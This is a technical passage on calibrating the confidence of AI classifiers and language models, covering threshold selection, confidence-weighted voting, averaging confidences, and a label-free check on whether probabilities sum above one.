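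Jev, the commercial classifier that Molas discusses, also needed labels from the new domain to correct its confidence, although its maker, TypeSafe, sells it as calibrated through reinforcement learning. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Temperature scaling with 50 labels cut the median calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. This is one test, by a company, of a model that does not write out reasoning.

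Users can also skip the curve and choose a threshold by finding the lowest confidence above which enough of the labelled answers are right. The threshold will look better on those labels than it really is, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Rafe and Das (2026) tested their thresholds on separate labels in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, which extracted facts from Texas crash reports. Strict targets require many labels. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 accepted answers in the test sample, even if all of them are right.

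### Voting with confidence

A user who can generate several responses to each question can also use confidence to choose among them. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the stated confidence of the responses that give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, whereas a plain majority vote picks the most frequent answer.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
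| 12 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The majority vote picks 12, the most confident response is 18, and the weighted vote picks 15, which has some agreement and high confidence.

Damani and colleagues compared these methods using the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. Accuracy, averaged over HotpotQA and the six other datasets, rose with the number of responses under every method, and the weighted vote did best. It also beat two methods that used the average probability of a response's words in place of its stated confidence. Because the accuracy average includes HotpotQA, the training domain, it doesn't show how much the weighting helps on new domains alone.

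Weighted voting can tolerate some miscalibration. If every confidence is too high by the same factor, all the totals grow by that factor and the same answer wins. But if the model states 100% every time, as RLVR models nearly do, the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote. Voting also can't correct a mistake that appears in every response. Voting changes how often the chosen answer is right, so a user who wants a probability for that answer should fit the correction curve to voted answers.

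Averaging can also improve the confidence in a single answer. Damani and colleagues kept the solution and answer fixed, had the model write several analyses of its uncertainty, and averaged the resulting confidences. The Brier score improved modestly as they added analyses.

The size of the gain follows from the squared error. For confidences *q*₁ to *q*ₖ in one answer with outcome *c*,

average of (*q*ᵢ − *c*)² = (average *q* − *c*)² + variance of the *q*ᵢ.

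Averaging the confidences from several analyses of the same answer lowers the Brier score only by their variance. If the analyses give 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average confidence scores about 0.007 lower than the three confidences do on average. Damani and colleagues found that the confidences for a fixed answer usually varied little, so averaging could improve the score only slightly. Averaging doesn't correct shared overconfidence, so if every analysis is 0.2 too confident, the average is also 0.2 too confident.

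### A check that needs no labels

Some overconfidence can be detected without grading any answers. If only one of several answers can be right, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling several responses to a question, averaging the confidence given to each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. For example, if a model gives "Sydney" an average of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.6, the total is 1.3, so at least one average is too high.

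On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 1. Outside its training domain they exceeded 1, though by much less than the RLVR model's. The model can thus be confident in contradictory answers to the same question, and a user who sees only one response would not notice.

A total below 1 does not prove good calibration. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is only one confidence to add, so the check always passes. The total also tends to grow as more responses bring in new answers, so comparisons between models need the same number of samples from each. If the program treats "France" and "French" as different answers, the total will be too high even if the confidence is accurate.

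The check is more informative when the user has a complete list of options, because the probabilities must then add up to exactly 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied. Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities, read from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word, added up to only 0.71 on average. These sums show, without any graded answers, that Jev gave each label about 0.05 too much on average and Qwen about 0.10 too little.

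Dividing the probabilities by their total makes them add up to 1, but it doesn't necessarily make each one right. Li and colleagues also asked Jev to choose among all three labels at once. The probabilities from its separate answers differed from those for the three-way choice by 0.091 on average before rescaling and by 0.096 after it.
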